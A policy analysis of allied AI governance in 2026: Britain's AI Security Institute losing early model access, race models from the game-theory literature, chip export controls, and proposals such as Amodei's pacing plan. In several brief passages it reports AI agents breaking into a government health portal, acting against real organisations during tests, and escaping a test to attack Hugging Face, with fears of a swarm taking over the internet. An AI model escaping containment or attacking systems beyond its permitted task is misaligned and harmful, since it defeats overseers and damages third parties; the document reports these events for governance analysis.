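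The date the restriction ended is also uncertain. According to Butcher, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, but that is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph articles, so AISI may have gone without new models for a different length of time. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days if AISI got the model on 11 October, but no public source seems to show that it did.

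On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so this test is not evidence that those two had resumed sharing. According to The Indian Express, Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He added that a country that depends on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

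AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November, which is better evidence that OpenAI was cooperating again.

### Did American review delay any release?

Nothing published suggests that a review delayed any launch in September, though a developer might have held a model back for a week without saying so. Anthropic and OpenAI released their three models two days before the request became public, so either American reviewers had finished by then or the companies did not wait for them.

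If two governments test a model one after the other, the second loses its testing time unless the developer agrees to wait. Suppose a developer plans to release a model 30 days after finishing it, the US government uses all 30 days, and AISI needs 28. If both start on the first day, the developer has both sets of results before the launch. If AISI has to wait its turn, it finishes on day 58, and the developer must either postpone the release by four weeks or launch without the British results. The 30 days is the maximum in the June executive order, and the other figures are invented. But the launch of Mythos 5.1 shows that a developer will go ahead without AISI.

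The September request therefore mostly harmed safety, since it could leave AISI no time to find flaws before a launch. But AISI had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, so it could not have run all its usual tests on the September models even with full access.

A US government review delayed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, though no ally was involved. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners. It had not expected the government to approve each customer and to limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The wide release came about two weeks later for American and foreign customers alike, judging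 by the date of the system card.

A restriction like the one on Mythos 5.1 delays deployment to allied users. A British bank that gets a model two months after its American competitors has to defend itself with older tools in the meantime, but the developer can keep training the next model. The public record doesn't show when the first foreign organisation received Mythos 5.1.

The June order might have slowed development slightly, because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who could not use the company's best models in their work for two weeks. Other staff had to leave their usual work to build a new safeguard. The effect can't have been large, since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially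 halt new deployments. That would reduce the revenue that pays for training, but the government did not apply the standard that widely.

### Who should test first?

The security case for American review is that a new model may be able to break into computer systems whose flaws nobody has had time to fix. If American officials see the model first, they can warn the owners of power grids and banks before anyone else has it. The day before Politico's report, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government health data portal in June.

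Mint suggests that the White House may also have worried about giving foreign governments powerful models that its own experts had not assessed. Even a friendly government has intelligence agencies, and might prefer to exploit a flaw in American software before reporting it. Each extra tester also adds a risk of theft or accidents. In August, AISI disclosed that its own test agents had acted against real organisations. That would have been a reasonable ground for caution, though no American official appears to have cited it.

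The British government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders". A model on general sale reaches British and American hospitals on the same day, so Britain has the same need to know beforehand what it can do. AISI also has more specialists than CAISI, so making it wait leaves much of the available expertise unused when problems are easiest to fix. The government had motives besides safety, too. Losing access to new models was an embarrassment, as Andy Burnham was in New York that week arguing that AISI should have a leading role in international AI safety.

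The American case is persuasive for a model like Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards and which the developer can restrict to a few organisations for as long as necessary. It is much weaker for a model that will go on general sale within days, because hostile users will then have it too and making Britain wait longer protects nobody. The official's stated reason, "because they're American companies", concerns ownership, so it would justify review even if a model posed no danger. Giving American reviewers a head start of a few days, then testing in both countries at once, would keep most of the security benefit and still leave AISI time to find flaws before the launch.

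### Could Britain secure its access?

A written guarantee from Washington would be the simplest remedy. The Technology Prosperity Deal does not promise access to unreleased models, but the governments could add a promise with a fixed waiting time, such as seven days after American testing begins. Because the memorandum is non-binding, that promise would be only as reliable as the rest of the deal, which Washington suspended within three months. A place on an approved list, like the one Lutnick drew up in June, would have more legal force, but he could remove AISI at any time.

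AISI could seek a guarantee from the developers instead. In June, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for the testers. It could offer AISI similar terms. But a contract would not protect AISI from an export order, and even an informal request pressures a company. Politico's report, as relayed in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, describes the developers as having to choose between refusing AISI and displeasing the White House.

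Parliament could require developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain. This would stop companies from withholding a model from AISI merely for convenience, and a developer facing an informal American request to do so could reply that British law left it no choice. The clause the government proposed adding to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might create part of this duty.

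A British law can't override an American one. If the Commerce Department forbids a company to share a model and Parliament forbids it to sell the model untested, the company can obey both only by staying out of the British market. AISI would still not get access to the model, and British users would lose it too. Developers might accept this because Britain is a much smaller market than the United States. Google DeepMind would find the law hardest to avoid because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London. The EU could make a similar threat more effectively because developers would risk losing far more customers.

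Under a shared clearance system, security-cleared British specialists would join the American review from the first day. This would address the fear of leaks and give CAISI staff that its small budget cannot pay for. The staff exchanges both governments already plan could be a starting point. But the US would decide whom to clear and could withdraw a clearance, and allies can be slow to recognise each other's vetting, as they have been under AUKUS. British testers might also have to keep their findings from the public, or even from their own ministers, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a British institute.

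Shared clearance is probably the most useful of these remedies because it gives the United States something in return. Like any arrangement, it still needs American consent as long as American companies own the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the dispute that AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI testers and research neglected problems, such as how to identify and trace what AI agents do. AISI could do both without Washington's permission, but ministers would not learn from this work what an unreleased model can do.

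## Does an allied bloc intensify the race with rivals?

An allied bloc can raise or lower the danger of the race with China, depending on whether it does more to increase hostility or to widen the leader's margin. The research and investment agreements have added too little computing power to have much effect on either. Allied export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but they have also given China a stronger reason to make its own chips. No government appears to have used the extra time to slow AI development.

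### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

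| Symbol | Meaning | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability | 0 to µ, all equally likely |
| µ | Highest possible capability; when it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners | Above 0 |
| s | The safety level a team chooses | 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning | 0 to 1 |
| Δ | Difference in capability between the top two teams | 0 to µ |

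A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 after a disaster. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, but a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e = 1.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

s = Δ ÷ e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

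The leader wants the highest safety level, s, that won't tempt the second team to overtake it. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team therefore won't try to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American team has a capability of 0.9, a Chinese team has 0.5, and enmity is 0.8. The capability gap is 0.4, so the American team chooses a safety level of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The Chinese team could match the American score only by cutting its safety to 0.1, which would make winning worth 0.1. Letting the Americans win is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.5, also 0.1, so the Chinese team has no reason to take the risk.

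A leader in the model can't simply decide to be safe, because its rival might then overtake it. If the American team chose a higher safety level of 0.6, the Chinese team could win with a level just under 0.2. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.2 to the Chinese team, compared with 0.12 for letting the Americans win, so it would overtake, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 80 per cent.

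Teams in this model speed up by giving up safety, so anything that makes the race more dangerous also tends to make it faster.

### What an alliance changes

An alliance might raise the leader's capability by pooling chips, money or researchers. It might also make the rival more hostile, or lead the rival to invest more. Starting from the same example, these changes have very different effects:

| Situation | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
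|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Alliance adds 0.2 to the leader's capability | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Enmity also rises to 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 40% |
| The rival also adds 0.3 to its capability | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 70% |

The danger depends only on the ratio of the gap to enmity. An alliance makes the race safer if it widens the gap by a larger percentage than it raises enmity, and more dangerous if enmity rises by the larger percentage. The original model holds capability fixed, so the table compares four separate races and does not predict how a rival would respond.

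The number of teams and what they know also matter. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ ÷ (e × n). If each knows only its own, it chooses s = c ÷ (e × n − e + 1). Both formulas have a ceiling of 1. With µ = 1, the average chances of disaster are:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
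| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

If an alliance merges two of three teams whose capabilities are public and enmity stays at 0.5, the risk falls from 53 to 42 per cent. If the merger doubles enmity, the risk rises to 67 per cent. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

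None of the real agreements has merged any teams. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the others still compete as they did before the Technology Prosperity Deal. The agreements may lower enmity between allies, but there was little of it to begin with. Enmity with China was already high, and any they add would be on top of that.

### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In the model that Armstrong and colleagues use, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states, i and j. The probability that state i wins is

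P(i wins) = exp(m × kᵢ) ÷ [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

where k is a state's capability minus its safety. The number m, which they call decisiveness, measures how reliably the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5, and more than 99 per cent of the time if m is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves the chance of winning. Two states compete less if they learn that one is far ahead, but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. In the simulation Emery-Xu and colleagues ran with high enmity, public information was safer than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, was below about 6, and more dangerous above it.

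This affects how allies should handle their test results. When the British and American institutes reported that China's Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American models, they gave American developers less reason to hurry. A report that the two sides were level could have given them more reason to hurry, particularly if both sides believed that going slightly faster would decide who won the race.

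The missile race of the 1950s shows how ignorance of a rival's strength can intensify a race. In 1957 the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated their production, and the United States began a rapid build-up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model.

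They also find that both states invest less in safety if the losing state's work can cause a disaster too, because each then benefits less from its own caution. An alliance that slows China without making Chinese development any safer would leave this part of the risk in place.

A larger lead may not be safer. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, implies that a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A likely reason is that a very hostile state that is far behind has little to lose by gambling on an unsafe system. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), judging by its title, reports a similar effect in a stylised game. If China behaved this way, an alliance that only added to the leader's capability might not reduce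 the risk.

### What the models leave out

Allied companies race against each other as well as against China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories with no foreign rival. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power each could use for research. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the size of the difference is only illustrative. But if commercial rivalry alone can produce most of the speed, a secure lead over China would do little to slow American developers.

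Merging the companies would not completely solve this. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that teams inside a single project could still race, and that regulation could reduce racing without a merger.

Governments also contain officials with different goals. While some American officials described AI as a contest that the country had to win, others allowed NVIDIA to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats those sales as evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that wants chip revenue, a trade truce and technological supremacy at once will not behave like a team in the model.

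Armstrong and colleagues' biggest assumption is that the race ends with the first powerful AI, which decides everything. But according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some states will see AI as a technological race with ordinary economic and strategic stakes. A country that came second would then lose some sales and influence, so it would have less reason to give up safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks to get the next model of fighter jet.

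Whether states race may depend more on how dangerous they think AI is than on who is allied with whom. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms deciding whether to race and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. An alliance that shared convincing evidence of danger with its rivals might therefore do more for safety than one that added chips.

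### How allies aligned their controls on chips

The clearest case of allies acting together against a rival's AI industry is their control of chipmaking equipment. It began before the Technology Prosperity Deal and Pax Silica, so neither caused it.

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It needed allies' help to restrict the tools, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip, and Japanese companies make other tools that advanced factories need. If those companies had kept selling to China, American toolmakers would have lost customers and the restrictions would have hurt China much less.

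In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding. Japan then required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment from July. The Netherlands had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and from September 2023 it also required export licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation. Neither country named China in its new rules.

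Chinese chipmakers stocked up on machines in the eleven months between the first American export rules and the Dutch ones. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. An alliance that announces its intentions long before it acts can therefore speed up a rival's purchases for a while.

The controls remain hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they depend on checking who uses a chip after its sale, spotting resale through other countries and stopping buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves provide no way to do any of this. Allies can help by inspecting shipments and sharing customs records, which may matter more than another joint declaration.

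### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

U.S. technology controls probably intensified the race with China, but nobody knows by how much. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who adapted by using permitted chips and more efficient models.

People who think the controls failed often cite DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model came close to the best American models in January 2025. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on NVIDIA's H800, which NVIDIA designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Chinese companies could buy the chip legally until the United States tightened those rules in October 2023. R1 is good evidence that the first limits were too loose and that DeepSeek's engineers were skilled, but weaker evidence about what Chinese developers can do under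 the stricter limits that followed.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more broadly that the controls do not secure a lasting advantage. It reports that Chinese firms stockpiled chips, used cloud services to get around the rules and sped up their own innovation. It also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But research spending and patents measure effort, and a company may spend more because it has lost its supplier. Its customers may still have fewer chips for several years.

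Chinese developers' dependence on foreign hardware suggests that the controls limit them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites estimates that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made before the American rule of November 2026. The institute expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Companies would be unlikely to rent abroad or smuggle chips on this scale if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful as foreign ones.

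The November rule targets both sources. The day after its release, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 per cent respectively, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt China's developers now and help its chip industry later. One day of trading is a poor forecast, but the other evidence most plausibly suggests the same outcome.

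Chip controls can't undo training that has already happened. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a Chinese laboratory can still publish the weights of a finished model. The controls may therefore slow the development of Chinese models more than their deployment worldwide.

### How China responded

China at first responded to the November rule only with angry statements. 蔺 (2026), in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also accused Washington of long-arm jurisdiction, or applying its laws outside its territory. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, but also asked for talks.

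The threat was credible because China controls much of the supply of minerals that chips, magnets and batteries need. Under the trade truce that followed the leaders' 2025 meeting in South Korea, the United States had tacitly held off new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. China had suspended its limits on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until November 2027. The truce on rare earths was due to end earlier, on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*.

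China was also preparing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. The proposal came a month before the American rule, so it can't have been a response to that rule, but it may well have been a response to the previous four years of controls.

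China does not appear to have taken any countermeasure aimed specifically at the Pax Silica declaration. In November it was reacting to an American export rule when it made its threats, not to anything the declaration's members had agreed. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, except perhaps Taiwan.

Beijing may not separate the two so clearly. On 17 November, while Beijing was protesting against the rule, President Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan in Manila. He sought closer cooperation on AI and promoted deals to make the four countries less dependent on any single supplier of critical minerals. If such deals succeed, China will lose some of its ability to retaliate, which gives it a reason to use that ability soon.

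China's most lasting response is to build its own chip industry. It was trying to do so long before the 2022 controls, but they gave Chinese developers a reason to buy local chips even when American ones were better, and that guaranteed demand helps Chinese chipmakers improve. The controls probably slow China in the short run, but in the long run they may leave it with a supply chain that the US and its allies cannot cut off.

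### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Supporters of a strong bloc argue that a leader with a comfortable margin can take more care. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. Its members would include the main or only producers of the most advanced chips. The paper argues that with a clear lead, the project would face less pressure to race and would have time to test its systems thoroughly.

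How much time a lead provides depends on how the follower makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that stops while a follower continues. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning closes about 11 per cent of the capability gap each month. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less left to learn, so one that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Both of those figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so neither is an estimate of China's real position.

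The model is more useful for comparing policies. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Chip controls could therefore give a careful leader a lot more time. But in Gan's main case, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader, which chip controls don't stop.

If the November rule removed 40 per cent of China's computing power, which would require perfect enforcement and no replacements, China's own research would slow by about 23 per cent, because research speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of computing power. That research supplies only 19 per cent of China's initial progress, so by this rough calculation its total progress would at first slow by only about 4 per cent. The effect would grow as China caught up and relied more on its own research.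 Until then, protecting trained models and research methods from theft might do more to preserve a lead than restricting chips.

Fudenberg and Koh show that using a lead for safety can be in the leader's own interest. In one of their equilibria, the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. This equilibrium is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models, because each can build a lead in secret before the other can react.

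The opposing argument is that building a bloc makes both sides hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws people and computing power away from it. The leader has then gained its lead at the expense of its own safety work. Forethought adds that a government that has created a joint project to beat China may find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead. It concludes that merging Western projects could either increase or reduce racing between the United States and China.

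A large lead could also provoke the rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that fears another is about to gain a decisive advantage and might start a war to prevent it. The leader then needs to show that it would not abuse its position, which is difficult for an alliance that publicly says it intends to dominate.

Both sides of the argument assume that governments would know when they were far enough ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a larger lead always makes the country more secure and a unilateral pause makes it less secure. A government that thinks this way will never consider its lead large enough to slow down. The argument that a lead provides extra time is convincing only if the leading country decides beforehand how it will use that time.

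### Has any leader used its lead to slow down?

No government appears to have used a lead in AI to slow down alone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, as Gan notes. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety research could catch up, and several of his competitors supported him. Calling for a slowdown is different from using a lead to slow down alone, and the usual objection was that a rival would press ahead.

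OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, which is closer to what supporters of a secure lead have in mind. But the company did not attribute the decision to a lead over China, its closest competitors were American, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe are discouraging. The Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so losing its rival did not make it careful. The United States discovered in 1961 that it had ten times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, but still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Building more missiles is not the same as rushing an unsafe technology, and two cases can't establish a rule. But both programmes had gained enough money and political support to continue after their original justification had gone.

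Allies also have little control over how the United States uses a lead they helped to create. The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted their own companies' sales to China, but neither can make an American developer use the months gained to work on safety.

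## Could allied governments slow frontier AI together?

America's allies could probably set common safety standards without the United States, but they couldn't slow the training of frontier models much unless it joined them. Britain and its partners did not ask developers to train more slowly in any of the agreements they made or planned in late 2026. The head of an American AI company made the best-known proposal for a slower pace, which depends mostly on American law.

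### Standards, a slower pace or a halt

People who call for control of AI may want common safety standards, a slower pace of development or a halt. Common safety standards tell developers what to test, report and protect, but let them train as fast as they like once they comply. Slowing the pace would mean limiting how quickly models become more capable, for instance through a cap on computing power or a compulsory gap between model generations. A halt would stop all training beyond some level, for a fixed time or until somebody shows that such training is safe.

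Standards can slow development too, depending on when they apply. If a developer must finish ten weeks of tests before it starts training the next model, the tests could delay that model by ten weeks. But the official texts of late 2026 that mention the timing of tests place testing before release, so training of the next model can continue.

The demand for a halt comes from campaigners. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A 2023 open letter, signed by Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among others, asked for a six-month pause in frontier development (Gizmodo, *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*). No allied government appears to have taken up either demand.

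### The Call for Control and the G20 pact

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Canada, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore. They make three requests:

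- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

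The Call's organisers deliberately left out any request for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. The Call sets no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*), so its "mandatory" tests are only a recommendation. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls in *Statement* but said the urgency required practical solutions.

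The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed for Canada and had also discussed a "technology stability" board to regulate AI with other leaders. But when reporters asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, its AI minister pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

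On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Hours later, Stan reported, Andy Burnham told the same assembly that he would seek global AI standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain was due to lead in 2027. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it formed small working groups to agree on principles that each country then put into practice (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026)).

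On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee four principles for the pact, which enikos.gr lists from Politico's reporting:

- human control of AI
- transparency about laboratories' new discoveries
- independent verification of how developers manage risk
- the greatest possible benefit from the technology

He also read from a letter in which AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*). If AISI is right, a pact on standards may not be enough, because standards alone don't give the people who oversee AI more time, and none of the four principles limits the speed of development.

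The timetable is also slow. Leaders' representatives would settle the outline in meetings up to March 2027, and the leaders would sign in Manchester that November. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. According to enikos.gr, some British officials therefore imagine governments first agreeing on technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, and only later attempting a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, expected even the technical standards to take years to develop fully.

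In September, G20 members backed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that favours separate rules for each sector, discourages new regulatory bodies for AI and asks governments to consider what is lost when products are delayed. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the support was unanimous, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. If he was right, Germany, Canada and Australia supported this text in the same month as they asked the UN to explore an international institution. The two positions are compatible if the institution only verifies and advises, but the US can cite the Carolina Principles against anything stronger.

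### Britain's agreements with Canada, Norway and the EU

Britain's smaller agreements would do more to help testing than to slow frontier AI. Under their renewed partnership, the UK and Canada plan to develop interoperable security standards so that each can recognise practices the other accepts. They also plan to pass sensitive reports through Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The partnership therefore still relies partly on a channel that includes the United States.

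On 12 November, ministers "committed to explore" six areas of collaboration in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share testing practices and knowledge of advanced models. But the list begins with accelerating cooperation on compute infrastructure and also includes joint development of military AI. If the statement affects pace at all, it is more likely to speed up deployment. It creates no legal obligations, and the cooperation depends on available resources.

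British and EU leaders plan to launch a digital partnership in 2027. ITPro's *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reports that it could cover AI safety, digital wallets and quantum computing, but that its structure is undecided. In the joint statement, both sides also promise to protect their "regulatory autonomy", so the partnership is unlikely to create a single set of AI rules.

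*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI developers pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The pledge also sets a standard for testing and reporting, which developers can meet without slowing down.

### Amodei's proposal

The clearest plan for slowing frontier AI is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, which has made progress much faster since about the summer. The second is that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months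 a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check how it trains models as well as what it releases. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would keep their chip controls while trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China.

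Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei asks governments to require them at other companies, and he needs governments' help even more with the limits on progress. Under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output. The exemption for joint research only partly protects such agreements, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei would prefer a law that covers every American frontier developer, including those that would refuse to join voluntarily.

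Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined such a law in November. It would require risk assessments, audited tests and embedded evaluators, set "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pace development in general. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause if every country took part. His answer would show whether he rejects a pause in principle or only doubts that China would keep to it.

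Other allies have a small part in this plan. Nearly all the companies that would have to agree are American, and the British and French governments can't exempt them from American competition law. British and EU competition authorities could obstruct an agreement, though, because their rules also cover foreign companies that sell in their markets. They might help most early on by saying what kind of pacing agreement they would allow.

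Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators. Musk endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That would slow deployment but not development, so Altman, Musk and Anthropic's CEO may not have agreed to the same thing.

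Washington accepted the parts of the plan that would not slow AI development. The voluntary White House Accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States and China set up an incident hotline. But Trump opposed slowing down because he thought America could not risk losing its lead, and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, replied that a global framework without China was not global, and suggested that the American companies wanted to slow China's progress (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

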